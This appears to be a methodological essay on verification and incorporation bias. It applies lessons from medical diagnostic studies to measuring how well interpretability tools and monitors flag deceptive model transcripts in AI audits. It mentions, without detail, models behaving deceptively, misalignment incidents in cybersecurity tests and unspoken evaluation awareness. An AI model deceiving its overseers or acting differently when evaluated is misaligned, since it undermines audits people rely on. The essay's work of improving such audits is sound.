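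A Begg–Greenes correction based on the test result alone would not solve the problem. In the scenario above, it would bring specificity to about 68% but lower sensitivity to about 80%, because autopsies overrepresent patients whom the test missed and the composite detected. Applying the correction separately to each combination of test and composite results would remove the bias in the simulation. Karch and colleagues doubt that this would work with real patients, since younger patients are more likely both to have an autopsy and to have the disease, whatever their results. Researchers could also group patients by age, but they could not correct for factors that nobody recorded.

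The choice of standard could have affected patients. The 2012 study compared 14-3-3 with another protein, tau, whose results doctors and families had not received. If the true specificity of 14-3-3 was 70% but appeared to be 40%, a tau test with a specificity of 50% would have looked like an improvement. Karch and colleagues estimate that switching to such a test would have given about 1,000 more patients a year in Germany a false positive result, some of them with treatable conditions.

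### Discordant verification in a model audit

In a model audit, a deep investigation corresponds to the autopsy, and the auditors' overall verdict corresponds to the composite. Anthropic gave such a verdict in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, where it raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity tests. If interpretability findings also contribute to such a verdict, the verdict can't serve as an independent standard for the tools that produced those findings.

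Auditors also have good reason to investigate conflicting evidence first, such as a flagged transcript in which the model seems to behave well. In the running example, behavioral evidence appears in half of the deceptive transcripts and 5% of the honest ones. Suppose auditors investigate 40% of the transcripts where the flag and the behavioral evidence both indicate deception, 20% where neither does, and 60% where they conflict. If the auditors analyze only the investigated transcripts, sensitivity appears to be 65%, fairly close to the true 60%, but specificity appears to be 77% instead of 90%. If they investigate only the conflicting transcripts, specificity appears to be 32%.

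The analogy fails because auditors have options that doctors lack. A patient can have only one autopsy, and the family usually decides whether it happens. Karch and colleagues say that removing a test from an established diagnosis is rarely possible in medicine, because doctors have already used it in their decisions. Developers can copy a model for several teams to examine, and they can choose at random which models or transcripts to investigate. One team can reach a verdict without the tool while another uses it on an identical copy, so auditors don't have to settle for one flawed standard for sensitivity and another for specificity.

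The medical comparison also fails in a way that makes auditing harder. The simulation treats autopsy as error-free, but no investigation of a model comes close to that unless someone planted the answer in the model. An autopsy examines brain tissue while the 14-3-3 test examines cerebrospinal fluid, but a deep investigation of a model may use the same probe or NLA that is under evaluation. Even the most thorough standard available may therefore have incorporation bias, and making more copies of the model doesn't fix that.

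### Correcting one bias and leaving the other

Suppose reviewers read all 300 flagged transcripts in the running example and a random tenth of the 1,700 unflagged ones. Because they can see the flags, they mislabel half of the 180 false alarms as deceptive, but they make no other mistakes. They label 210 flagged transcripts deceptive instead of 120, and they find 8 deceptive transcripts among the 170 unflagged ones they read.

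| Analysis | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 60% | 90% | 40% |
| Selective checking, correct labels | 94% | 47% | 40% |
| Selective checking, half of false alarms confirmed | 96% | 64% | 70% |
| The same labels after the Begg–Greenes correction | 72% | 95% | 70% |

The researcher applies the correction properly, scaling the 8 misses up to 80, which gives a sensitivity of 210/290 and a specificity of 1,620/1,710. The correction fixes the mix of flagged and unflagged transcripts but leaves the labels unchanged, so the 90 honest transcripts that the reviewers mislabeled still count as successes for the tool. The positive predictive value stays at 70%. That figure would have been correct if selective checking were the only bias, so a researcher who knew only about that bias would trust it.

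Reading more transcripts makes the error harder to notice. With 170 unflagged transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 59% to 86%, which just includes the true 60%. If the reviewers read all 1,700, the interval narrows to between 67% and 78% and excludes the true value.

The two biases shift sensitivity in the same direction but specificity in opposite directions, so their effects on specificity can cancel. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 90% of the false alarms, the uncorrected specificity would be 162/180, which equals the true value of 90%. Correcting for selective checking would raise it to 99%. A plausible specificity is therefore no evidence that a study is free of both biases, and correcting only one of them can make an estimate worse.

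To fix the labels, the researcher could draw 60 of the 300 flagged transcripts at random, mix them with unflagged ones, and give them to new reviewers who can't see the flags. About 24 of the 60 would be deceptive. Scaling up to all 300 gives 120, and the Begg–Greenes correction then yields a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%. The small sample adds uncertainty, but the estimates are no longer systematically wrong.

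### What a biased study can still show

When nobody can repeat a study properly, the direction of its bias may still allow a conclusion. Imaging of children's shunts, for example, looked like a poor test despite a bias in its favor, so it probably is one. Kohn and colleagues also discuss a study of lung scans for detecting blood clots, in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans. Only 55 of them had the definitive X-ray, which showed a clot in 5. The other 76 had only follow-up, which found no clots. The negative predictive value appears to be 126/131, or 96%, but this is an upper limit because follow-up could have missed clots that an X-ray would have shown.

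The argument has to be applied to sensitivity and specificity separately. If a tool has a measured sensitivity of only 30% in a study where reviewers mostly checked flagged cases, its true sensitivity is probably even lower. A low specificity in the same study would be weak evidence against the tool, because selective checking lowers specificity. The 40% specificity reported for the 14-3-3 test therefore does not show that the test was poor.

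It can also be hard to tell the direction of a bias. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well SAE features detect concepts in text. It took the concepts from the SAEs' own lists of feature labels, which seems to favor the SAEs. The features still had an average AUROC of 0.695, compared with 0.942 for a simple method that subtracts the average activation on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it.

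But language models had written the labels, and a wrong label meant testing a feature on a concept it didn't represent. When the researchers used labeled examples to choose the features instead, the AUROC rose to 0.917, so the apparent advantage had probably lowered the original score. The first result shows only that SAE features chosen using automatic labels are poor detectors.

*AxBench* also found SAEs weak at steering a model's output toward a concept. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got much better results by labeling features with the topic tags that users had put on forum posts. Steering then worked almost as well as a light form of fine-tuning, but still worse than prompting the model. They kept only the best-matching features, so their result doesn't show how well a typical feature steers.

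### A negative result that survives the argument

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether three interpretability tools help explain a model's behavior. In one example, the open-weight model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function that generates random numbers in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were called "max" and "min", although "max" didn't set the maximum. When an AI investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30.

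The researchers collected 1,294 claims that an edit to a prompt would change how often Gemma behaved in a certain way. About half were true. Claude Opus 4.8 estimated the probability that each claim was true, using either the transcript alone or the transcript and one tool (an SAE, an NLA or an activation oracle). Across all the settings they tried, adding a tool changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero.

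Neither verification bias nor incorporation bias affects this comparison. The researchers determined whether a claim was true by editing the prompt and running the model again, so a different tool output would not have changed the answer. They also did not use the tools to choose the claims.

The study was biased in the tools' favor because the researchers tried different settings on the same claims they used for the evaluation. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimizing the prompts and settings for each tool. Choosing the best of many settings on the test data normally inflates a score, yet even the best result was negligible. Because the bias favored the tools, this result supports the researchers' conclusion that these tools, used this way, did not help Opus predict the effects of edits.

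Other features of the study may have made the tools look less useful. Opus could often infer a cause by reading the transcript, which left less for a tool to add. The researchers filtered out behaviors without a concrete cause, which may have favored causes that a reader can guess. However, the result was the same without the filters. They also excluded steering and other interventions, because these would come close to running the experiment that Opus was supposed to predict. Nobody knows how well a perfect predictor could have done. The result therefore applies to using activation-reading tools to help a capable model that already has the transcript.

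The tools' output usually mentioned both the concept that the edit changed and the behavior in question, but rarely connected them. The NLA's output explicitly included the causal link for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit changed the behavior. A tool can therefore detect a concept correctly without revealing what the concept does. This gap may also explain why similar tools did better in some contests with planted behaviors. Karvonen and colleagues point out that narrow training often makes a planted flaw show up as an idea absent from the prompt, whereas the cause of a natural behavior is usually in the prompt.

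Karvonen and colleagues consider the result a bad sign for harder questions, such as whether unspoken evaluation awareness caused a behavior. That inference is reasonable for the causal part of the question, but the study did not test whether the tools can detect the awareness.
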